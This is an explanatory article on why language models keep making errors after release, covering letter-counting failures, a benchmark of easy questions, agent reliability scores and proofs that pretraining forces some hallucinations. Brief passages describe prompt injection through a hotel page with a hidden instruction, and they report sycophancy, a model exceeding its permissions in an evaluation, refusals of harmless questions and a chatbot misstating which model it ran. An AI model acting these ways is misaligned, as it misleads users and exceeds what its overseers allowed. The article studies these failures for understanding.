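# Why language models keep failing after release: rare errors, adversarial failures and claims of a threshold

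## Two kinds of failure and what it means for them to persist

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models, which now also write software, search the web and carry out tasks for users. They do much of this very well, but they occasionally get easy questions wrong, and people who try to make them misbehave still sometimes succeed, although developers have trained against both problems for years. The two problems differ in their causes and in how researchers measure them, and saying that either one persists can mean several things.

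### From training to an answer

A language model is a neural network with billions of weights, numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts these weights. In *pretraining*, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, which at each point assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that confidently continues "to be or not to" with "the". The model receives a high penalty, and the adjustment makes "be" more likely next time. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text fluently but struggles to refuse harmful requests.

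*Post-training* is all the training that follows, meant to make the model helpful, accurate and safe. The developer may train the model on chosen examples, or reward some outputs and penalise others based on human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the field by more than 100 independent experts. The decision to release a model therefore rests partly on a finite set of tests that won't include most of what users later type.

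Users rarely interact with a model alone. The developer adds hidden instructions, filters and tools such as web search, and may put several models of different sizes behind one chat window. ChatGPT is a system of this kind, and GPT-5 was one of its models.

After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed until the developer updates them. Hernández-Lobato (2026) explains in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* that the facts and corrections a user supplies go into the prompt, which the model re-reads at every request, and are gone once the request ends. A chatbot that admits a mistake has therefore learned nothing lasting from it, and the next person to ask starts from the same weights. Some experimental models are exceptions, such as the one in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), but ordinary products do not work that way. Developer updates can also make a model worse. In April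 2025, changes in post-training made ChatGPT more sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree), and OpenAI had to roll the model back, as CSET recounts.

A language model with fixed weights can answer the same question correctly now and incorrectly a minute later. The model outputs only a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software usually draws one of the likelier tokens at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a different draw early on can lead to a different conclusion. The chance of each outcome stays constant as long as the weights, the settings and the full input are the same. The *elicitation probability* of a behaviour is the chance that one sampled answer to a given input shows it.

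This makes "can the model do it?" a different question from "does the model do it every time?". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of easy questions from Google DeepMind, measures both. It samples six answers to each question and uses them to compute pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, and pass^k, the chance that all k are. Suppose five of the six answers are right, so a single try succeeds 83% of the time. Any four of the six answers include a correct one, so pass@4 is 100%. But only five of the 15 ways to pick four answers avoid the wrong one, so pass^4 is 33%.

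### Rare failures and adversarial failures

A *rare failure* is a wrong or unwanted output that a model gives on a small share of ordinary inputs, when nobody is trying to cause it. For example, a parent checking spelling homework might ask a chatbot how many r's are in "strawberry" and be told two, which was a common answer for a long time. Even if a model gets a question wrong nearly every time, the failure is still rare if such questions are a small share of what people ask.

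An *adversarial failure* is a wrong or unwanted output that happens because someone searched for an input that causes it. On 28 April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple* (2026) reports that users then looked for a word it would still miscount, and one who tried "cranberry" got the answer one instead of three.

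The cranberry question is innocuous, and if a cook had asked it out of curiosity, the same wrong answer would have been a rare failure. It is an adversarial failure here because someone was looking for questions the model gets wrong. This changes the statistics, because ordinary users ask whatever questions they happen to have, while a person looking for failures discards every question the model gets right.

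Most adversarial failures that worry developers are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users sometimes obtain harmful outputs just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A *prompt injection* is text planted in material that a model reads, which diverts it from its user's task to someone else's, so the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. For example, a traveller might ask an assistant to compare hotels, and one hotel's web page might contain a hidden line telling AI assistants to recommend that hotel above the rest.

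### Averages, worst cases and rates over a set

Write $p(x)$ for the elicitation probability of a failure on input $x$, and $D(x)$ for the share of ordinary use that consists of $x$. Then the average failure rate and the worst-case failure rate are

$$\text{average} = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x), \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_x\, p(x).$$

A model's average and worst-case failure rates can differ greatly. Suppose a model faces a million equally common questions, always fails on ten of them and never fails on the others. Its average failure rate is 0.001%, and its worst-case rate is 100%. If further training fixes nine of the ten, the average falls by 90%, which is a real gain for ordinary users. The worst-case rate is still 100%, and anyone who knows the remaining question can make the model fail at will.

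Nobody can measure either quantity directly, because developers do not know in advance what everyone will ask, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. They can measure the failure rate over a stated set of inputs $S$, which is the average of $p(x)$ over that set. How informative this rate is depends on how the set was assembled.

One such figure appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model announcement from September 2026. OpenAI built an evaluation from difficult or impossible tasks that may lead a model to go beyond what it has permission to do. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. That is a large improvement on those tasks, but it does not establish the model's average failure rate across everything users will ask, or how the model behaves on the worst input somebody might construct.

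Selection can also push a rate upwards. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on their panel got it wrong at least once in four tries. Their set therefore over-represents the easy questions that models find hard, and a user with easy questions of the everyday sort should meet fewer errors than the scores suggest. (Even on this set the five best models get 96% to 98% right on a single try.)

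### What "still fails" can mean

Suppose a developer announces a fix and a critic replies that the model still fails. The critic could be making any of these claims:

- *The same input still fails.* The question that someone originally reported continues to produce wrong answers.
- *The same type of failure still occurs.* The reported question may now be fine, but other questions of the same sort go wrong.
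- *Some failure still exists.* Somewhere among all possible inputs there is at least one that produces a wrong or unwanted output.

If the same input still fails, then the same type of failure still occurs, and if the same type still occurs, then some failure exists. Neither inference works in reverse. The three claims also require different evidence to refute. A single input can be checked by running it many times, but checking a type requires a sample of new questions of that type, and even a sample with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. No amount of testing can establish that no failure exists anywhere. Because models sample their outputs at random, very many odd outputs have at least a tiny chance of appearing, so the claim that some failure exists is very likely true of any model.

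The middle claim depends on how we define the type of failure. The strawberry error belongs to the types "miscounts the r's in names of berries", "miscounts letters" and "gets easy questions wrong". The broader the type, the easier it is to show that it persists, and with a type as broad as "makes mistakes", the middle claim becomes the claim that some failure exists.

Letter counting has a long enough public record to show that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Part of the difficulty comes from tokens. The software that cuts text into tokens for GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*). The model receives a code for each piece and no letters. Capitals or a stray bracket produce different pieces, and the model has to learn the spelling of each from its training text. This makes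 the task awkward but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens, so a model that had stored the number of r's in each token could add them up: one in "str", none in "aw" and two in "berry".

In 2024, ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, could already count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, according to *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. But when the blogger asked it to count the e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence, it got three of the first ten words wrong, counting three e's in "becomes", for example. The old error was back in December 2025, when ChatGPT, by then running GPT-5.2, counted two r's in "strawberry" and two in "raspberry" (Gülen, 2025, *GPT-5.2 still counts two r’s in strawberry*). So an input that has stopped failing can fail again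 under a later model, though a single reported answer can't distinguish a change in the model from an unlucky sample.

OpenAI made its announcement in April 2026, under the heading "at long last". When TechRadar's writer tried GPT-5.5, it correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry", which also has three. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* also reported that "strawberry" was fixed, but that ChatGPT repeatedly counted one r in "cranberry". In these few trials, the original input no longer failed, but the same type of failure still occurred. Both outlets suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer. Their only evidence was this pattern, which extra training on one famous question could also produce.

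OpenAI's announcement also covered a puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. 9to5Google got the correct answer, but on the same day TechRadar's writer was told to walk. Random sampling could explain the disagreement, or the two accounts could have been using different models. It takes repeated trials on a known model to tell whether even a single input still fails.

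An experiment by Rabe and colleagues shows that fixing a model's answer to one question implies little about its answers to similar ones. They trained two small models on the same text in the same order, but gave one of them extra information about how each token is spelled. When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the plain model answered 2 and the modified one correctly answered 3. On 2,450 letter-counting questions about other words, the modified model scored 27.4%, against 12.6% for the plain one, so it still miscounted nearly three times in four. Both models have fewer than a billion weights, far fewer than anything on the market, so these percentages do not carry over to commercial products. Small open models can also be right by coincidence. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that versions of Gemma and Qwen overwhelmingly answered "1" whatever the word, which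 is correct only when the letter occurs once.

This is why Kelly and colleagues group their questions into families. Each of the 136 families has one original question and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout, but not the task. A model gets full marks for reliability only if it answers all four correctly on every attempt, so memorising the answer to the original helps very little.

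Another episode shows why a claim that a failure persists has to name the system. In September 2026 a video circulated in which ChatGPT's voice mode kept saying that "seventeen" has three e's (it has four), even after spelling the word aloud. Landymore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the voice had told the user it was running on GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model. An OpenAI employee corrected this, saying that voice mode ran an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to stronger models but had not done so here. The video shows that this type of failure still occurred in the product, but it is not evidence about GPT-6.

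Failures like these become contentious when someone makes a *threshold claim*, which says that a model has entered a new category, such as "generally intelligent" or "safe to release". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the first kind of claim about GPT-6 Astra. Assessing such a claim requires deciding which failures would count against it, in what sense they must persist, and at what rate.

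## How often leading models fail questions that people find easy

For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models 544 easy questions, six times each. The resulting 58,752 answers can be used to calculate a failure rate, which anecdotes about individual mistakes cannot provide.

### Writing and grading the questions

The team started from posts on X and Reddit that showed newly released models making elementary mistakes. It used these to list narrow skills, such as counting objects, sorting a list or tracking where something has moved, and wrote new questions for each. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

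To be included, a question had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models available at the time also had to have answered it incorrectly. The writers then made variants of each question and kept only those that at least one model in a slightly larger panel got wrong. This left 315 families of questions.

Next, four people answered each original question using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The team kept the 251 families whose original question at least three of the four got right. An audit then removed 115 of these, nearly half, because a question or its official answer was ambiguous, the automatic grader mishandled it, or a variant had changed the task. The team found this many problems even though it had set out to write easy questions and had already tested them on people, and the questions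 in viral screenshots get no such audit.

The final exam has 136 families of four questions. The questions in 79 families come with an image, and those in the other 57 are text only. Models answered without web search, code or any instructions beyond the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, judged whether each final answer matched the official one. As a check, Claude Fable 5.2, a rival company's model, reviewed a sample of the failures. It flagged about 3% of the wrong answers, or 0.3% of all answers, as possibly correct.

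### From six answers to a score

Suppose a model answers a question $n$ times and gets it right $c$ times. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ answers out of $n$. The fraction in pass@k is the share of picks that contain only wrong answers, and pass^k is the share that contain only right ones.

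Take the coffee mugs, and suppose a model gives the right number in four of its six answers. Its single-try rate, pass@1, is 67%. Since only two answers are wrong, no pick of four can be entirely wrong, and pass@4 is 100%. Only one of the 15 possible picks consists of the four right answers, so pass^4 is 1/15, or 7%. The other possible results come out like this:

| Right answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
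|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kelly and colleagues score a whole family by multiplying its four pass^4 scores. The product estimates the chance that 16 answers, four to each question, are all right. This measure is harsh, since a model that gives 23 right answers out of 24 across a family scores only 33%. The corresponding lenient measure is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right.

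### Results, and how the errors cluster

The five strongest models are almost certain to get at least one of 16 answers right in every family. When all 16 must be right, they score between 80.5% and 92.4%. The table below shows these five models and four others. Its last column is the single-try rate raised to the 16th power, the score a model would get if every answer had the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others.

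| Model | Single answer right | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% | 34% |
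| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

With only 136 families, the scores for all 16 answers have margins of error of four to eight percentage points, so the order of neighbouring entries in the table could easily change.

The gap between the last two columns is more informative than the ranking. A model that was right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right about 72% of the time, since $0.98^{16} \approx 0.72$. GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly less accurate than that on a single try, but it gets all 16 right 92.4% of the time. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families.

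The published figures also show that much of the bunching is on individual questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get four answers to the same question right 91.5% of the time ($0.978^4$), but the measured figure is 97.5%. At that rate, if failures on the four questions in a family were independent, the family score would be about 90.4% ($0.975^4$), close to the measured 92.4%. So the model tends to fail the same question repeatedly, but failing one question is only weak evidence that it will fail the other three in the family.

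GPT-6.2 Astra gave about 73 wrong answers out of 3,264. Its pass@4 of 97.9% implies that it always or almost always failed about 11 questions. If it got each of those wrong all six times, they account for 66 of the errors, leaving about 7 for the other 533 questions.

The elicitation probability of a failure is close to zero on most questions and close to one on a few, so these results can arise without one answer influencing the next. Asking again often fixes a random slip, but on a question that a model always fails, it yields the same mistake with added confidence. Weaker models make more random slips. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-answer score comes from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and half from questions that it got right in only some of them.

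The same pattern holds within families for the other strong models. For each of the top 12, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model has trouble with just one question and solves the other three on all six attempts. A critic who posted one of these questions could get a wrong answer on every rerun, while a defender who changed the names or the picture would probably get a right one. Both reports would be accurate, because repeated failure on one question is only weak evidence that the model fails on that type of question.

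Models from different companies also tend to fail the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. The variant may contain something that is hard for every current model, or it may have a subtle fault that the audit missed. Kelly and colleagues report that it passed their checks but concede that some ambiguous questions and wrong official answers may remain. Such faults would hardly matter for most of the models, but the best one has only about 11 stubborn questions left, so two or three faulty ones would be a sizeable part of its remaining error.

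### Pictures, text and reasoning time

About 10% of all answers failed, and 95% of those failures were wrong answers. Most of the rest were refusals or answers that ran out of space. Only Anthropic's models refused, and the questions they refused were harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its 16-answer score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The two commonest were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Since 58% of the questions have an image, part of that 73% simply reflects what the exam contains. Even so, a question with an image was at least about twice as likely to get a wrong answer as a question without one. Many of the mistakes were small: in 173 of 303 counting errors, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 8% of wrong answers, the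 model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one in front of it, or went along with a false premise. (A language model assigned these causes after reading one failed answer per model and question. A second model chose the same cause 84% of the time and put the visual share at 72%.)

Most current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the user or developer can set how much. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-answer score from 63.1% to 80.5%. Almost all of the gain came from tasks with text and symbols. Its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Across the 18 models, extra effort added an average of 28.5 points on questions with strict formatting or wording constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects in a picture. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's score on vision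 tasks fell from 62.1% to 47.9% with more reasoning, although with 51 vision families a drop of that size could be partly due to chance.

GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try error rate fell from 5.1% at low effort to 2.2% at its highest setting, but its pass@4, the share of questions it solved at least once in four attempts, was 97.9% at both. This suggests that the extra reasoning removed occasional slips on questions the model could already solve at low effort, but left about as many questions unsolved after four attempts.

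A little reasoning can provide most of the improvement. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 8.0% of cases with no reasoning, 36.6% with a little and 44.7% with a lot. For some models the setting barely matters. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at its highest. Turning up the reasoning for easy questions would therefore help most models with spelling or sorting tasks, but would do little for counting mugs.

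### Comparing the models with people

On the 136 original questions in the final exam, individual human answers were right 90.8% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the team used these same people's answers to select the questions, keeping only those that at least three of four people had solved. On all 315 original questions, before that filter, people scored 80.3%. They worked without a calculator or copy-and-paste, and the reviewer attributed nearly all their errors to ordinary carelessness, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

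People and models also find different things hard. On the 315 candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and symbol tasks (76%). On the questions that were kept, the models averaged 98% on mathematics and symbols and 83% on vision. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that one person got wrong. This is a good reason not to assume that a model will succeed at a task a child could do just because the model succeeds at harder ones.

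The exam has no human results comparable to its headline measure, because each person answered an original question once and nobody answered the variants or the same question repeatedly. If human slips were independent, a person who was right 90.8% of the time would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. The models' results show that such estimates can be far too low. People's slips may well be more random than a strong model's, since someone who miscounts once will often get it right on a second look, but that is a guess. Human baselines on tests of this kind are often based on little data. The 83.7% human baseline on a set of trick questions in SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* comes from nine people.

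### What the filter does to the rates

The exam includes only questions that some model had already failed, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% error rate probably overstates how often it fails everyday easy questions. The exam can't show by how much. However, the team did not choose the questions based on GPT-6.2 Astra's errors. Of the 18 models, 16 came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so their scores show how often later models fail questions that earlier models failed.

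The filter distorts comparisons over time because the questions were selected using the mistakes of a panel of models that included GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 got all 16 answers right in 51.7% of cases, against 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairer starting point because it was not on the panel. It scored 54.2%, and GPT-6 Astra then reached 83.4%. That is a large improvement in a short time, even if GPT-5.6 Sol shared some of its predecessor's weaknesses.

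### Simple tasks, reworded problems and repeated runs elsewhere

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kinds of error on tasks made longer but not harder. A small chance of error at each step adds up over many steps. In one task, models had to count how often each word on a list occurs in a paragraph. With one word to count and a short paragraph, GPT-4o always counted correctly within five attempts. With six words and a longer paragraph, it did so only 30% of the time. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 95% on that version, but fell below 40% with three or more words to count and paragraphs of at least 2,000 words.

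Malek and colleagues also took 97 well-known puzzles and made them trivial. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. With those numbers they can't, and proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. Models that did well on the famous versions did poorly on the trivial ones, often because they repeated the famous solution. Every model did better when the same trivial problem was about football fans, so the models could do the reasoning, and the resemblance to a familiar puzzle was causing mistakes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study's percentages are out of date. But the same mistake also appears in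 Humanity's First Exam, where 8% of wrong answers followed a familiar puzzle or a false premise.

Rewording alone is less of a problem than it was. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, turned 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 test questions by paraphrasing them, adding typing errors and changing the layout, among other changes. The four models tested were all small or fairly old. The stronger ones handled the surface changes well, but all four did badly when a question included a contradictory instruction or rested on an impossible premise. Given an impossible premise, they tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. Planting an instruction to ignore the problem is closer to an attack than to everyday use, but people often ask questions with false premises.

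How reliable agents (models that use tools over many steps to carry out a task) appear to be depends heavily on how researchers define reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on customer-service and general-assistant tasks, five times per task. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. They cite Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) for the point that a highly capable system can still be unreliable.

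It is easy to read too much into the conclusion, because their measures are deliberately separate from accuracy. One measure, outcome consistency, equals $(2\hat p-1)^2$ for each task, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 for five successes, 0.36 for four, and 1 again for none. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of its tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The agent with the best overall reliability completes 74.6% and has an outcome consistency of 0.83. Users would see far more failures with the first agent, even though the two consistency scores are close. Such scores could therefore stay flat while the number of failures users see falls steeply.

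Scores that count only successes give a more direct answer, and they vary with the task. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests long chains of software requests in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The leading models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 points when they had to succeed five times out of five instead of once, while the small GPT-5.4-mini lost 26.3. Losses are bigger on harder work, such as the audit tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), where Claude Opus 5.5 completed a task 69% of the time on one try, 87% at least once in eight tries, and 44% on all eight. If errors were independent, the last figure would be about 5%, so failures cluster on particular tasks here too. In *MultiVerse* (2026), which covers everyday jobs that someone might delegate to an agent, running the same model on the same task a second time changed the outcome in about 21% of cases.

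Since 2024, the main change has been in which kinds of easy questions models fail. On the mathematical and rule-following families in Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra now gets all 16 answers right 98.3% of the time. It scores closer to 90% on vision, on spatial tasks, and on everyday reasoning and language, though the last category has only 18 families.

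## Why training on text leaves errors on ordinary inputs

Some errors on ordinary questions originate in pretraining, when a base model learns to imitate text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model which imitates its training text well will produce some plausible falsehoods, called *hallucinations*, even if that text contains only true statements. The worse the model is at telling valid statements from errors, the more hallucinations it must produce.

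### Using a text generator as a classifier

The proof considers only plausible statements, not gibberish, and divides them into a set $V$ of valid statements and a set $E$ of errors. The training text comes from a source that produces each statement $x$ with probability $p(x)$. Kalai and colleagues assume that this source never produces an error, because the many errors in real text would only raise the model's error rate. The base model gives each statement probability $\hat p(x)$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in $E$.

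Now imagine a quiz, which Kalai and colleagues call *Is-It-Valid*. Half of its items are statements from the source, which are all valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. A base model can take this quiz without further training. If $\hat p(x)$ is greater than $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, the statement counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of quiz items that this rule gets wrong. Then

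$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the model is from matching its source in one particular respect.

Suppose every statement from the source has the form "this person's birthday is on this date", and the source mentions each of 1,000 people equally often. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The training text gives the birthdays of 800 of these people. A model that imitates the source well gives each of those 800 statements a probability of 1/1,000. It mentions the other 200 people a fifth of the time, as the source does, but it has no information about their birthdays, so the best it can do is spread that fifth evenly over 200 people and 365 dates. Each of these statements then gets a probability of 1/365,000.

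That is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the rule marks every statement about the 200 people as an error and is wrong only about the true ones. True statements are half of the quiz and a fifth of them concern these people, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 10%. Since $\delta$ is zero here, the bound is 20% minus 1/364, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is slightly higher, at 19.9%, because 20% of its statements are about the 200 people and 364 out of 365 of those give the wrong date.

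The general proof covers two ways the rule can get a quiz item wrong. The first is to accept an error. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the quiz, and the rule accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The model therefore generates that error at least twice as often as it appears in the quiz.

The rule may also reject valid statements. If these make up 20% of the source, a model that matches the source must also produce low-probability statements about 20% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because there are only $|V|$ valid statements and the model gives each low-probability one a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors.

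The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as when it asks for someone's birthday. For a yes-or-no question the term equals one, which makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

Let $A$ be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$. Then $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, the gap between how often the model produces these statements and how often the source does. A model with a small gap is *calibrated* in a weak sense. (A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance.)

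A model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated. Suppose a model repeats only the 800 birthdays from its training text. It makes no mistakes, but statements in $A$ make up 100% of its output and only 80% of the source, so $\delta$ is 20% and the bound drops below zero.

Pretraining works against this kind of caution. The usual training objective is to minimise the loss $\mathcal L$, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over text from the source. Imagine a knob that multiplies the probability of every statement in $A$ by a factor $s$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. At the model's current setting, $s=1$, the slope of the loss is

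$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal L}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(A) - p(A).$$

If the two differ, a small, simple adjustment would lower the loss, and a network with billions of weights can presumably make it. But the argument concerns the loss on the source as a whole, so a model that had merely memorised its training text could do very well on that text and remain badly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions as their evidence from real models. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards some outputs over others.

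### Facts that appear once

In the birthday example, we knew that the training text left out a fifth of the source. Developers don't know this figure for real text, but they can estimate it with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next item will be new is the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose a body of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. A new mention from the same source is almost equivalent to the removed one, so there is also about a 20% chance that it is about someone whose birthday the text doesn't give.

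Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to language models. Their result concerns *arbitrary facts*, which no rule connects to anything else in the text. For example, nobody could work out from other people's lunches whether a particular woman had a tuna sandwich last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get *systematic* facts wrong. One such fact is that 572 is less than 120,523, which a reader who has learned how numbers work can tell without having seen the comparison before.

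The later paper by Kalai and colleagues obtains the once-seen result from the Is-It-Valid bound and extends it to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". Let sr be the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training text, $N$ the number of examples, and $|E_c|$ the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

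$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The second term lowers this bound by about half a percentage point. The third lowers it by another half point with a billion training examples but by 12 points with a million, so the bound is useful mainly for very large bodies of text. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is no higher than about the share of facts that appear exactly once, so the bound can't be raised much.

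The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays never appear in the training text. The birthdays that appear once only indicate how many such people to expect, so a model could memorise all of them and still have the predicted error rate. It may get some of those wrong too, but the theorem doesn't require it. A larger network would not help, since the theorem holds for any learning method and the missing birthdays can't be worked out from the text. Collecting more text may not help much either. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share that appears once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

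The result doesn't explain errors about facts that appear repeatedly in the training text. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models seldom get it wrong. Most books and articles also appear several times, in reference lists, catalogues and their authors' web pages. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that the statistics don't force models to invent references. Models notoriously did so anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

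Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before, on film facts such as actor, director and year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is roughly half the rise that the bound's once-seen term alone would imply. Calibration also got worse, and the bound permits a lower error rate when calibration is worse.

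Miao and Kearns then trained four small neural language models on invented biographies and tried to disturb their calibration. In one model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition produced more false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8% to 10%. The numerical relationship varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide only to the direction of the effect. The experiment supports the mechanism, but these models are tiny by current standards, so we can't use it to estimate the error rate of a commercial model.

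### Patterns that a model represents badly

A model may also fail where there is a clear pattern, because it is the wrong kind of model for the pattern or has not learned it well. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the first case with trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the two before it. Such a model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The two preceding words are "out of" in both cases, so the model can't distinguish them. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

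Counting letters is the modern example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, how many D's there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten tries, it answered either two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. They infer that the pattern was learnable and that V3 was a poor model of it. Spelling the word out also helps because tokens hide individual letters.

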